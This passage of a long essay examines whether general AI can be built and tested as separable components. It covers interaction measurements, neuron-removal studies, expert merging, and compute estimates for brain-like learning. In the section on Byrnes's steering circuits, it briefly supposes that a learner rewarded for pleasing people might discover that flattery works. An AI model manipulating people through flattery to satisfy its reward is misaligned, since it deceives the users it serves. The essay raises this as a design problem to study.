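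If both assumptions hold, no test of intermediate progress will work, because a narrow program will always beat a half-built general one. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers should not worry much about getting impressive results along the way, though they say they have not proved any of this.

A system missing one part can look almost as bad as one missing several. Suppose a task has ten steps, each relying on a different component. A working component gets its step right 95% of the time, and a crude substitute 20%.

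| Components in place | Whole task right | Average success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 9 | 13% | 88% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 65% |

On the whole task, eight components look little better than six, and the tenth seems to produce most of the improvement. But the last column falls steadily, so a developer who scored each step would still see progress, as in the scoring objection to emergent abilities. Progress would be invisible only if the components depended on one another so much that each did even its own steps badly until the others were added. Real synergy would mean this, but Goertzel and Wigmore have not shown it.

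Evidence from brain injury suggests a milder version of the problem, in which a fault can be detected but is hard to trace to a particular part. In a comment on the essay, Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, wrote that tests can reliably detect trouble with planning but seldom show which underlying process is damaged in a particular patient, because planning depends on so many processes.

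An obvious reply to Goertzel and Wigmore is that a wrong design would also fail the intermediate tests. Suppose a sceptic gives a design a 10% chance of being right. If tricky synergy holds, a right design might fail each early test 95% of the time, and a wrong one 99% of the time. After ten independent failures, the sceptic should still give the design a 7% chance. If a right design would instead fail only half of such tests, the same ten failures should lower the estimate to about 0.01%. The hypothesis therefore makes almost any failure before completion weak evidence against a design. It might still be true, but a funder could not use these tests to tell a nearly finished general AI from one that will never work, and could reasonably ask for other evidence. A supporter could provide it by predicting which two components should help each other, and by how much.

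Events since 2011 count against the stronger hypothesis, at least as a claim about general intelligence and not just one kind of design. When another commenter asked why text compression would not serve as a measure of progress, Goertzel answered that small gains would come from minor tweaks, dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and intermediate progress might not be feasible. Compressing text well depends on predicting it well, so pretraining loss measures nearly the same thing. That loss has since fallen step by step over many generations of language models, and their general abilities have grown as it fell.

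Narrow programs sometimes outperform general ones for a while, as Goertzel and Wigmore would expect. The tiny puzzle solver TRM beat large general models on ARC-AGI in 2025, but such models were far ahead of it by the following year. Someone who favours OpenCog's design could fairly answer that language models are a different kind of system, whose parts nobody has to assemble, but they would then be giving up the idea that the difficulty comes from general intelligence itself.

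### Should people choose the divisions at all?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would advise against designing the parts by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first and then held them back. Search and learning methods that used growing computing power eventually won by a wide margin. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, he concludes that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover things for itself. He calls the contents of minds hopelessly complex and would have researchers give up simple pictures of them, which would include a division into faculties.

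Dividing a Go program's work between two networks made it weaker. The original AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to judge who was winning. For its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared separate networks with a single network that did both jobs, trained on the same games. The single network was slightly worse at predicting moves, so a team working only on move prediction would have rejected it. But it was better at judging positions, and it made the program about 600 rating points stronger, which gives an expected score of about 97% against the weaker version.

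AlphaGo Zero still kept its hand-written search procedure separate from its network, though, and transformers also contain a good deal of human design, including attention and the normalization layers. So some hand-made structure has lasted. It mostly leaves open what the system will learn, whereas a module for recognising objects by their edges, for example, fixes part of the answer in advance.

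Sutton's argument gives reasons both for and against testing parts on small hardware. If built-in knowledge helps most when computation is scarce, small experiments will favour the parts that large runs make obsolete. As with other scale-dependent improvements, comparing parts at several sizes is safer than comparing them at a single small size. On the other hand, general learning methods are usually short programs that run at any size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was visible in runs that used very little compute.

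Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view from neuroscience. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm everywhere, with different settings and connections in different areas. On this view, the cortex learns most of the familiar mental faculties, while separate circuits that genes specify in detail, largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, steer the learning with innate drives such as hunger and pain.

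Cortical tissue looks broadly alike across areas, and areas can take on new functions, which supports Byrnes's claim that they run the same algorithm. In blind people, regions that normally handle vision respond to Braille. When researchers rerouted signals from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, it developed responses to visual patterns. The animals could see with it, but less sharply than usual, so the areas are not fully interchangeable. They also differ in their layers and cell types, and neuroscientists disagree about how much these differences matter. Byrnes accepts such variation, but his claim is hard to pin down exactly because "the same algorithm" means less the more its settings differ between areas.

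If Byrnes is right, most of the divisions discussed so far are in the wrong place. A developer would need one learning algorithm that could handle vision, language and planning, rather than a separate project for each. A small team could start by testing the algorithm on a single kind of input. If it then failed on a second kind, despite enough data and a fair search for settings, that would suggest the team had the wrong algorithm. Byrnes also thinks that running such an algorithm would take fairly little computing power, a claim that a later section examines.

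The steering circuits are harder to test alone, even though they are a distinct and probably compact mechanism. For example, a drive might reward an agent for pleasing other people. In a small learner with no concept of other people, the drive might just reward whatever makes faces in view smile. A more capable learner with the same drive might come to care about people's opinions, or discover that flattery works. The developer could write and debug the drive on one chip, but would have to attach it to a capable learner to find out what goals it gives the agent.

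## How can a claim of separability be tested?

A drive for pleasing people is hard to judge in a learner that has no concept of people, and a similar difficulty arises whenever the value of one part depends on another. Developers can measure how much two parts depend on each other by building the system four times: with neither part, with each part alone, and with both. If y is the score of a build, the interaction between parts A and B is

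y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

Suppose A is a memory and B is a planner, with these invented scores:

| Build | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Memory only | 12 |
| Planner only | 13 |
| Both | 60 |

The memory alone adds 2 points to the baseline score of 10, and the planner alone adds 3. If neither affected the other, the full system would score 15. It scores 60, so the interaction is 60 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 45 points. A developer who tested the parts separately and kept only those that added at least 5 points would have rejected both, although together they add 50.

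König and colleagues define the effect of a change for one particular training recipe. That definition fits this case well because the memory adds 2 points in a recipe without the planner and 47 points in a recipe with it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 45 points.

An interaction near zero means each part adds about as much with the other as without it. A negative interaction means the parts do some of the same work. If each part alone scored 58 and the other two scores stayed the same, the interaction would be −46. Removing either part from the full system would then lower the score by only 2 points, so someone who removed them one at a time might think both were nearly useless, even though removing both would lower it by 50.

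### What can distort the result

Two parts can interact on one scoring scale and not on another. If a system scores 10 with neither part, 20 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 60 with both, the interaction is 20 points, because adding the separate gains predicts only 40. On a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero, because A doubles the score and B triples it whether or not the other is present. The developer should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. If a part raises the score without the other part but lowers it with the other part, no scale that keeps the scores in order can remove the interaction.

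Random variation is also a bigger problem for an interaction than for a single effect, because an interaction combines the errors of four builds. If each build's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of 4. An interaction of 45 points would still be obvious. To measure a small one with a standard deviation of 1 point would take 16 runs of each build, or 64 in total.

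Testing every combination of k parts takes 2^k builds, or 64 for six parts and 1,024 for ten. With 1-billion-parameter models at about $225 each, six parts would cost $14,400 and ten $230,000, before any tuning or repeats. Testing only single parts and pairs takes 22 builds for six parts, but misses any effect that needs three parts at once.

An interaction measured in small models may change with model size. A small planner may be too weak to query its memory usefully, so the interaction between them could be near zero in a small model and large in a bigger one. The developer should therefore measure it at two or three sizes, as with any improvement that depends on scale.

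Finally, the developer has to decide what replaces the planner when the system is tested without it. The replacement could be random choice, a fixed list of steps or a cruder planner, and the score will depend on which one the developer picks.

### Cheaper tests

Developers often lack the resources for all the builds, or are studying parts of an already trained model. In either case, they can use the tests below. Removal mainly gives evidence about whether a part has its own mechanism, joining and freezing about whether developers can train it alone, and swapping about whether they can evaluate it alone.

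| Test | Procedure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Disable the part in a finished system and see what gets worse | The part has a particular job in that system |
| Joining | Train parts apart, combine them, and compare the result with training everything together | Separate training loses little |
| Swapping | Replace the part with a better or worse version and leave the other parts alone | The part's own score predicts what it adds |
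| Freezing | Hold the part fixed while the rest trains, or the reverse | The two sides can work together through the existing interface |

A modular design needs another check before any of these, because training may not give each module the job its designer intended. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial problems for which they knew the right division of work. Each problem came with a label that selected one of 2 to 32 rules, such as a particular way of weighting and adding two numbers. They compared an ordinary network with networks that had one module per rule.

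When a program sent every problem to the right module, the modular network usually beat the ordinary one, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. When the modular network had to learn which module should handle which rule, it was only slightly better. Some modules went unused while others handled two rules, and this got worse as rules were added. Training failed to find the right division even when the choice of module could depend only on the label, although that division was available to these networks. Mittal and colleagues used generic hyperparameters throughout, so better tuning might have helped.

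### Removing parts of a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a removal test from brain research. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and found the 1% of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the made-up words. They disabled those units in ten models. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged models produced gibberish, while models with the same number of random units disabled gave something close to the usual ending. Disabling 0.125% of the language units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

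This shows that the units matter for language, but they may matter for everything else too. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't do any task given in words. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero can cause damage unrelated to their function, and that the method may simply have picked out neurons with unusual values.

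The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) tested 16 models and found that disabling the units selected for mathematics often harmed belief reasoning more than disabling the units selected for belief reasoning did.

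A convincing removal test therefore needs two sets of units and two tasks, and each set must matter more for its own task. The test again measures an interaction, with the damage from removal as the score. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applied this test to neurons selected for Chinese and for English, and found a positive interaction in all 17 models. But only the Chinese neurons were reliably selective on their own. This asymmetry reversed when the researchers chose neurons by how strongly they fired instead of by their effect on the loss.

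Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough removal study so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, on 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They then gave the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons for one task the values they would have had on the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on every other task.

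| Neurons chosen from | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average loss was 25.9% for pairs of tasks of the same kind and 2.5% for pairs of different kinds. The first figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the same-kind pairs. Giving the four kinds equal weight lowers it to about 19%, which is still much higher than 2.5%.

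Han and colleagues could disable language neurons and leave reasoning almost intact, which AlKhamissi and colleagues could not. The way each group chose the neurons is a more likely reason than the values Han and colleagues substituted, because setting the neurons to zero gave similar results. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which picks out whatever a model needs to read at all. Han and colleagues compared phrases such as "the key is" and "the keys are", which picks out something much narrower, and they disabled a smaller share of neurons. So even the apparent separability of language depends a good deal on what the researcher counts as language.

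Small models may not show these divisions. GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. A small group can still run this kind of test, because it needs no training, the models are public, and the parameters of the smallest one fit on a single H800 GPU.

Removal can also give weak or misleading results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that disabling the top 1% of syntax units lowered performance by an average of 0.76% to 20.91% across seven models. Perhaps other units can take over in some models, as in the invented case where removing either part lowered the score by 2 points. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal would produce speech like that of people with aphasia,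 a language disorder caused by brain damage. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, but searching until the symptom appears gives weaker evidence than predicting beforehand which heads would produce it.

None of these experiments tests separate training. Each model learned all its abilities together, and the groups of neurons formed along the way.

### Training experts apart and joining them

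Several teams have trained copies of one language model on different subjects and then combined them. Each copy's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, become experts in a mixture-of-experts model. A small router selects which experts handle each token. The experts share the other layers, such as attention.

In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, for 453 billion tokens in total. They added the original model as a fourth expert, averaged the shared layers, and trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

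*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoided this final joint training so that organisations could contribute experts without sharing their data. Each expert trained alongside a frozen copy of the same public model and learned to work with it, which allowed the experts to work with one another too.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to post-training. They added four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, to a 7-billion-parameter model and then trained only the router.

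| Study | Original model | Experts trained apart, then joined | One model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 40.7 | 47.9 | 44.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | 36.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Morrison and colleagues | 31.3 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

The rows use different benchmarks, and the comparisons within them are not quite fair. Meta's joined model used 11.1 billion parameters per token, while the single model used about 7 billion. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data scored 46.3, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from the mixture-of-experts design. In the second row, the single model used about twice as much computation as the joined model. With the same computation as the joined model and half the data, the single model scored 46.3, slightly below the joined model.

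Separate training therefore gave most of the benefit in these cases. In Shi's experiment, it gave about 75% of the improvement from joint training on the same data. But an average can hide a larger loss in one area. Morrison's joined model scored only 1.4 points below the retrained one overall, but 9.7 points below it on code (49.9 compared with 59.6).

Morrison's results are also enough to calculate a real interaction, though they include only one run per build. The table compares the original model, the maths and code experts before they were joined, and a model with both experts.

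| Score | Neither | Maths expert | Code expert | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 55.8 | 26.9 | 58.5 | −0.6 |
| Code | 11.8 | 22.1 | 50.4 | 48.1 | −12.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 72.4 | −27.0 |
| Overall | 31.3 | 39.3 | 38.8 | 42.3 | −4.5 |

The two experts hardly affect each other on the maths score. The overall interaction is negative mainly because each expert raised the safety score by about 24 points, and the joined model could gain that improvement only once. Both safety gains probably came from the general instruction data that the two experts shared. The maths expert scored 72.7 on safety when fine-tuned with that data and 43.2 without it.

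Experts usually have to be prepared for joining. When Shi's team trained them without the frozen public model, the joined score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the original. Averaging all the weights of Morrison's separately trained models, including the extra pretraining on each subject, gave a nearly useless model that scored 6.5. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging pure specialists improves one subject at the expense of another. When one expert answered at once and the other reasoned at length, the merged model had only one of the two modes. Experts trained on a mixture of goals combined much better. *SMAT* (2026) disturbs each expert's weights during training to imitate merging, and reports better merged models for less than 2% extra training time.

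All these experts also began as copies of the same pretrained model, so the experiments show that developers can add specialities separately to a model that already has general ability, but not that they can assemble general ability from parts that never shared a pretraining run. Training Shi's public model took 1 trillion tokens, or about $79,000 of computing at the rates used earlier, while training each expert took 50 billion tokens and perhaps $4,000 to $8,000. A small group could afford to train an expert if somebody else supplied the public model. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models*, which describes a survey of 29 methods for combining experts, expresses hope that reusable experts will help people with little computing power but notes that the base models remain expensive.

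### Swapping and freezing experts

Morrison and colleagues also replaced individual experts while holding the others fixed, though they had to retrain the router each time. A newer code expert scored 20.7 points higher on code than the old one before joining, and it raised the joined model's code score by 16.5 points. For an improved maths expert, the corresponding gains were 13.9 and 13.0 points. No other score changed by more than 1.9 points in either case. In these two swaps, an expert's gain before joining was a good guide to how much it would improve the joined model.

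In Meta's experiment, the average score after a short version of the final training was 34.7 whether the experts were frozen after being joined or trained along with the rest. Their knowledge was apparently good enough already, and the final training mainly adjusted the other layers to use it. Cutting each expert in half and using twice as many pieces per token barely changed the score (34.5). But when the team built each new module from pieces of all the experts, the score fell to 22.2.

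Morrison's team tried the reverse and froze the shared layers while an expert trained. This failed for tool use. The expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without this training, but it scored 46.4 when some of the shared layers were unfrozen. Tool calls use special new tokens, and the expert could not learn these alone because the layers that read and write tokens are shared. Freezing also prevented any progress in reinforcement learning on maths. A developer who had frozen everything except the expert might have blamed the expert for a fault in its interface with the shared layers.

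### Does vision need its own module?

Models that handle both text and images offer another test of modular design. A late-fusion model processes images in a separate encoder before combining them with text, whereas an early-fusion model processes both in the same network from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the two. Early fusion did better in small models, but the two designs performed about equally in larger ones. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory.

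The loss scaled as computation to the power of −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion. The difference between these exponents would change the ratio of the two losses by only about 0.2%, even after a ten-thousandfold increase in computation. A group testing small models would have found that the separate encoder had a disadvantage, which mostly disappears as models get larger.

But native multimodal models learn from text and images together from the start, even when they have a separate image encoder. The comparison therefore shows that giving vision its own module hurts performance little in large models, but it doesn't show how well a separately trained module would do. Meta's robot experiment with V-JEPA 2 is better evidence on that, because Meta froze a trained perception module and built a world model on top of it.

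### Do ten separate scores mean ten separate parts?

Abilities that are measured separately may not be separate parts. For example, in *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define general AI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten areas, each worth 10% of the total.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
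| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is useful because it shows a weakness that a single score would hide, which is that neither model could store new information from its experiences in a lasting way. But the same ten scores could come from a system with ten modules or from one network that does everything. Seven of the scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the table can't show whether one improvement raised all seven or each required a separate one.

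The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed mainly by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. Such patterns need not correspond to parts of a mind, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose a mind has 100 small independent elements and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 elements, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A statistician could describe the results with one general ability, although no single element produces it.

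The neuron experiments suggest that some of the boundaries between the ten areas are in the wrong place for language models. Hendrycks and colleagues put deduction in the same area as understanding other people's beliefs, which they call on-the-spot reasoning, and put mathematics in a different area. Han and colleagues found that logic shares many neurons with arithmetic and few with social reasoning. The ten areas can still be used to test what a system can do, but a developer should not use them as a plan for dividing the work.

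Critics have mostly objected to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for speed, though it may be unable to retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an arithmetic average assumes the abilities are independent and can make up for one another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. Neither average measures how the abilities interact, because nobody has varied one ability while holding the others fixed.

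*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the areas in advance, so nobody can drop the hard ones after seeing a system's results. It also notes that their definition does not require abilities to transfer to new conditions, which matters a great deal for a part that must work inside a new system. Newer scores seem to be rare. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 table, and the 57% score is probably a poor guide to current models.

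### What to state before the test

Supporters of a separability claim can easily explain away a bad result by blaming the interface, the other parts or the size of the model. They can avoid this by writing down four things before the test. In the example, a team has improved the memory of an AI agent.

| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| The interface | The planner sends a written question, and the memory returns one record. The team will not retrain the planner |
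| The test of the part alone | The right record for 95% of 1,000 questions collected from a real planner, compared with 85% for the old memory |
| The expected result after joining | Success on 500 tasks rises from about 31% to about 49% |
| The result that would refute the claim | A rise of less than 10 points |

To calculate the expected rise, suppose a task needs four correct records and the planner succeeds 60% of the time when it has them. The expected success rate is 0.6 × 0.85⁴, or 31%, with the old memory and 0.6 × 0.95⁴, or 49%, with the new one, a rise of about 18 points. With 500 tasks for each version, chance would typically move the difference by about 3 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to reduce the rise to less than 10 points.

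If the rise is too small, the team should check how often the memory returned the right record during the tasks. If it did so 95% of the time, the team misjudged how much the planner depended on the memory. If it did so only 87% of the time, the planner was probably sending different queries from those in the separate test, and the team should collect new ones.

The team should also say which model sizes the claim covers, and test at least two of them. If the team expects cognitive synergy between two parts, an interaction close to zero at a size the prediction covers would count against the design, even if the team had expected both parts to fail alone.

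## Could most of the work towards general AI be done on modest hardware?

Most of the work could be done on modest hardware if there is a learning method far more efficient than any in use today. Steven Byrnes thinks there is one, and that people working with small models may well find it. Nobody has demonstrated such a method, so he bases his estimates on how much computation the brain seems to perform. For language models, the answer is closer to no. Many improvements to them start on small hardware, but companies then test these ideas in experiments that a small group could not afford. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of such experiments would slow progress once AI systems do most of the research.

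### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes set out an early version of his case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He makes four assumptions:

- Human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a new arrangement of layers.
- People could understand it, although nobody does yet.
- Somebody will eventually work it out, and nobody will have reached equally powerful AI by another route first.

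He writes that he doesn't "exactly believe" these assumptions, and he doesn't argue for them in that post. He thinks that if they hold, it is plausible that developers who understood the algorithm would need less than ten years to build mature systems for training with it, and that a training run would cost less than $10 million. By "plausible" he means a probability above about 25%, and he says he cannot give a proper distribution.

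He expects developers to need as few as one or two full-length runs, "plus lots and lots of smaller-scale studies". He cites GPT-3 as a precedent. He believes OpenAI trained it only once at full size, using hyperparameters extrapolated from smaller models. GPT-3 worked the first time, although Kaplan's mistaken exponent made the run less efficient. But OpenAI already knew how smaller models of the same kind behaved, whereas the developers of a new algorithm would have to build that knowledge from scratch.

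In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core algorithm, which language models lack and make up for with computation and engineering. His evidence is that a fairly small genome specifies the human brain, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers. Once a method based on that core does anything impressive, he expects it to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, after 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

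If he is right, most of the work is finding the algorithm, and he thinks researchers who experiment with toy models are the ones likely to find it. The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that people can find it soon or that it would need little computation on a chip.

### What would a lifetime of learning cost?

The 2021 cost estimate starts from a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who had published a draft report on AI timelines the year before. She took a figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for simulating a brain, roughly the median in a report by Joe Carlsmith. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so simulating a brain from birth to adulthood takes

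10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $10 million in 2019. At the H800 rates used earlier, it would now be about $1.9 million, or 1% of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A company could afford that, but a good gaming card, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need 317 years to do the computation. Anyone who thinks one gaming card is enough must therefore expect an algorithm that learns as well as the brain with far less computation than simulating the brain would take.

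Cotra adjusted the lifetime figure in the opposite direction, multiplying it by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000 to get about 10²⁷ FLOP. One reason was that many existing models needed orders of magnitude more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Another was that manufactured objects tend to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thought training a mind was more like making something than running it.

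Even with this factor, she gave the lifetime approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast. It implied a good chance that some company could already have trained a world-changing model for $30 million to $1 billion, but none had. It also seemed to require a smaller model than she expected, trained on tasks that give feedback within seconds.

Byrnes replies that people could not have used an algorithm they didn't know, and that a brain-like algorithm should need about as much data as a brain does. Both replies follow from his assumptions, so they will persuade only people who already share them.

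Byrnes argues that the comparison with manufactured objects counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a chip. Byrnes assumes hardware that performs 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, so 10¹⁵ operations per second would use 200 kilowatts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the estimate already includes a ten-thousandfold disadvantage in energy. Multiplying by another 1,000 would imply 200 megawatts to simulate one person.

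This is a good answer about hardware, but the learning algorithm could also be inefficient. Developers might find one that works but needs a thousand times as many operations as the brain's. Carlsmith's figure cannot include those extra operations because it is for the brain's own algorithm. Byrnes avoids the problem only by assuming that people will discover the brain's algorithm and not a less efficient one.

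He expects the factor to end up far below 1 after a few years of improvement. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a ring of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm that a programmer could generate with one line of code for a sine wave. These examples are convincing for circuits whose function is known, but nobody knows how much of the brain's computation developers could shorten in this way.

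### From running on one chip to training on one

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates the computing power needed to run a finished system, not to train it. Byrnes estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, each second, and he allows one operation per signal. He would also reduce the result by a large factor, perhaps 100, because developers could implement the algorithm directly, though he doesn't justify that number. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit.

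An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming chip in early 2023, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this chip could run, at human speed, a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

The estimate for memory is less certain. Byrnes first thought an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Only the lower figure fits in the 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes did not change his main probability estimates. If a system had to store something for every synapse, he thinks it might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

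He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with scale, and still not have found the principle several years later. In that case, something like Cotra's factor of 1,000 would remain for some time.

Training adds to the computation required. A human brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a newborn's into a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes quotes an estimate that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. The estimate is apparently extrapolated from language models, and he has no firm explanation for the difference. Even with a ratio of 20, a chip just fast enough to run an adult mind at human speed would need 20 years to train it.

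By 2025 he guessed that "something like one consumer gaming GPU" would also be enough for training from scratch. He expected a training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks and to use a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He says these guesses rest largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend them in the 2025 post. Compressing 20 years into two weeks takes about 520 of the chips just described, or an algorithm that needs 520 times less computation.

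The table compares the estimates. For the language models of 2022 it uses PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP | Time on one chip at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Rent on H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's lifetime estimate, with the factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 317,000 years | $1.9 billion |
| Simulating a brain for 30 years | 10²⁴ | 317 years | $1.9 million |
| Byrnes's 2023 upper limit, for 30 years | 10²³ | 32 years | $190,000 |
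| A thousandth of PaLM's training | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 9.5 months | $4,700 |
| One chip for two weeks | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 weeks | $225 |

The estimates span nearly seven orders of magnitude, and nobody can test which is right until someone finds the algorithm. But Byrnes's lower figures would be much easier to believe if someone built a small learner that matched a transformer using a hundredth of the computation, and if that gain held or grew across several model sizes.

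Faster chips would not help if the learner had to gain its experience in real time. A robot that needed tens of thousands of hours of handling objects and talking to people would take years to train on any hardware, unless many copies could pool what they learned. Byrnes thinks a learner is unlikely to need so much real-time experience, and expects videos, books and virtual environments to be enough, with a little real-world practice at the end.

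### Would the first useful version need a large cluster?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to the 2025 post by arguing that inefficient versions of a new method would come before the efficient one. He expects somebody to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Companies already own such clusters, and they could benefit sooner by combining an early version of the method with language models.

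Suppose the first working version needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, or 10²⁷ FLOP. Only a large company could pay for that. If researchers then cut the requirement tenfold every year, which would be very fast, it would fall to one lifetime's computation (10²⁴ FLOP) in three years and to what one chip can do in two weeks in about seven. Cotra's factor of 1,000 could be right for the first version, and Byrnes's factor below 1 for a much later one.

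Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means little further work. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developers needed many years to build them. He disputes Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games from scratch and soon surpassed human players. He estimates that such a program would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best player.

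Byrnes had answered part of this in 2023, arguing that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group may well be first to find a method that improves much faster with computation. The group might then bring the method to human level on the hardware it has, without rewriting it to run on a huge cluster. He also replied to Greenblatt that early versions would be no better than language models, so nobody would be impressed until the method was almost complete. If so, poor early results would be weak evidence against the method, as with Goertzel and Wigmore's claim about OpenCog. Byrnes also doubts that adding pieces of the method to language models would help much, because he thinks developers already know about every useful piece except the cortex's learning algorithm.

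The transformer's history partly supports both Byrnes and Greenblatt, because the transformer was cheap to discover but most useful in very large training runs. Greenblatt seems to have the better argument about where a new method would first become useful, because a group with a promising result would have strong reason to rent more chips. A thousand H800s cost about $1.5 million a month, which investors would probably provide. His argument is much weaker support for the claim that the idea itself will come from a large company.

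### Could language models find the new method?

Byrnes expected language models to help in the search only in the way that programming libraries and search engines do. Events since 2025 have made that view harder to defend. To the objection that somebody would already have found a better method if one existed, he replied with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. He was not sure that even billions of dollars would have solved it. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the conjecture.

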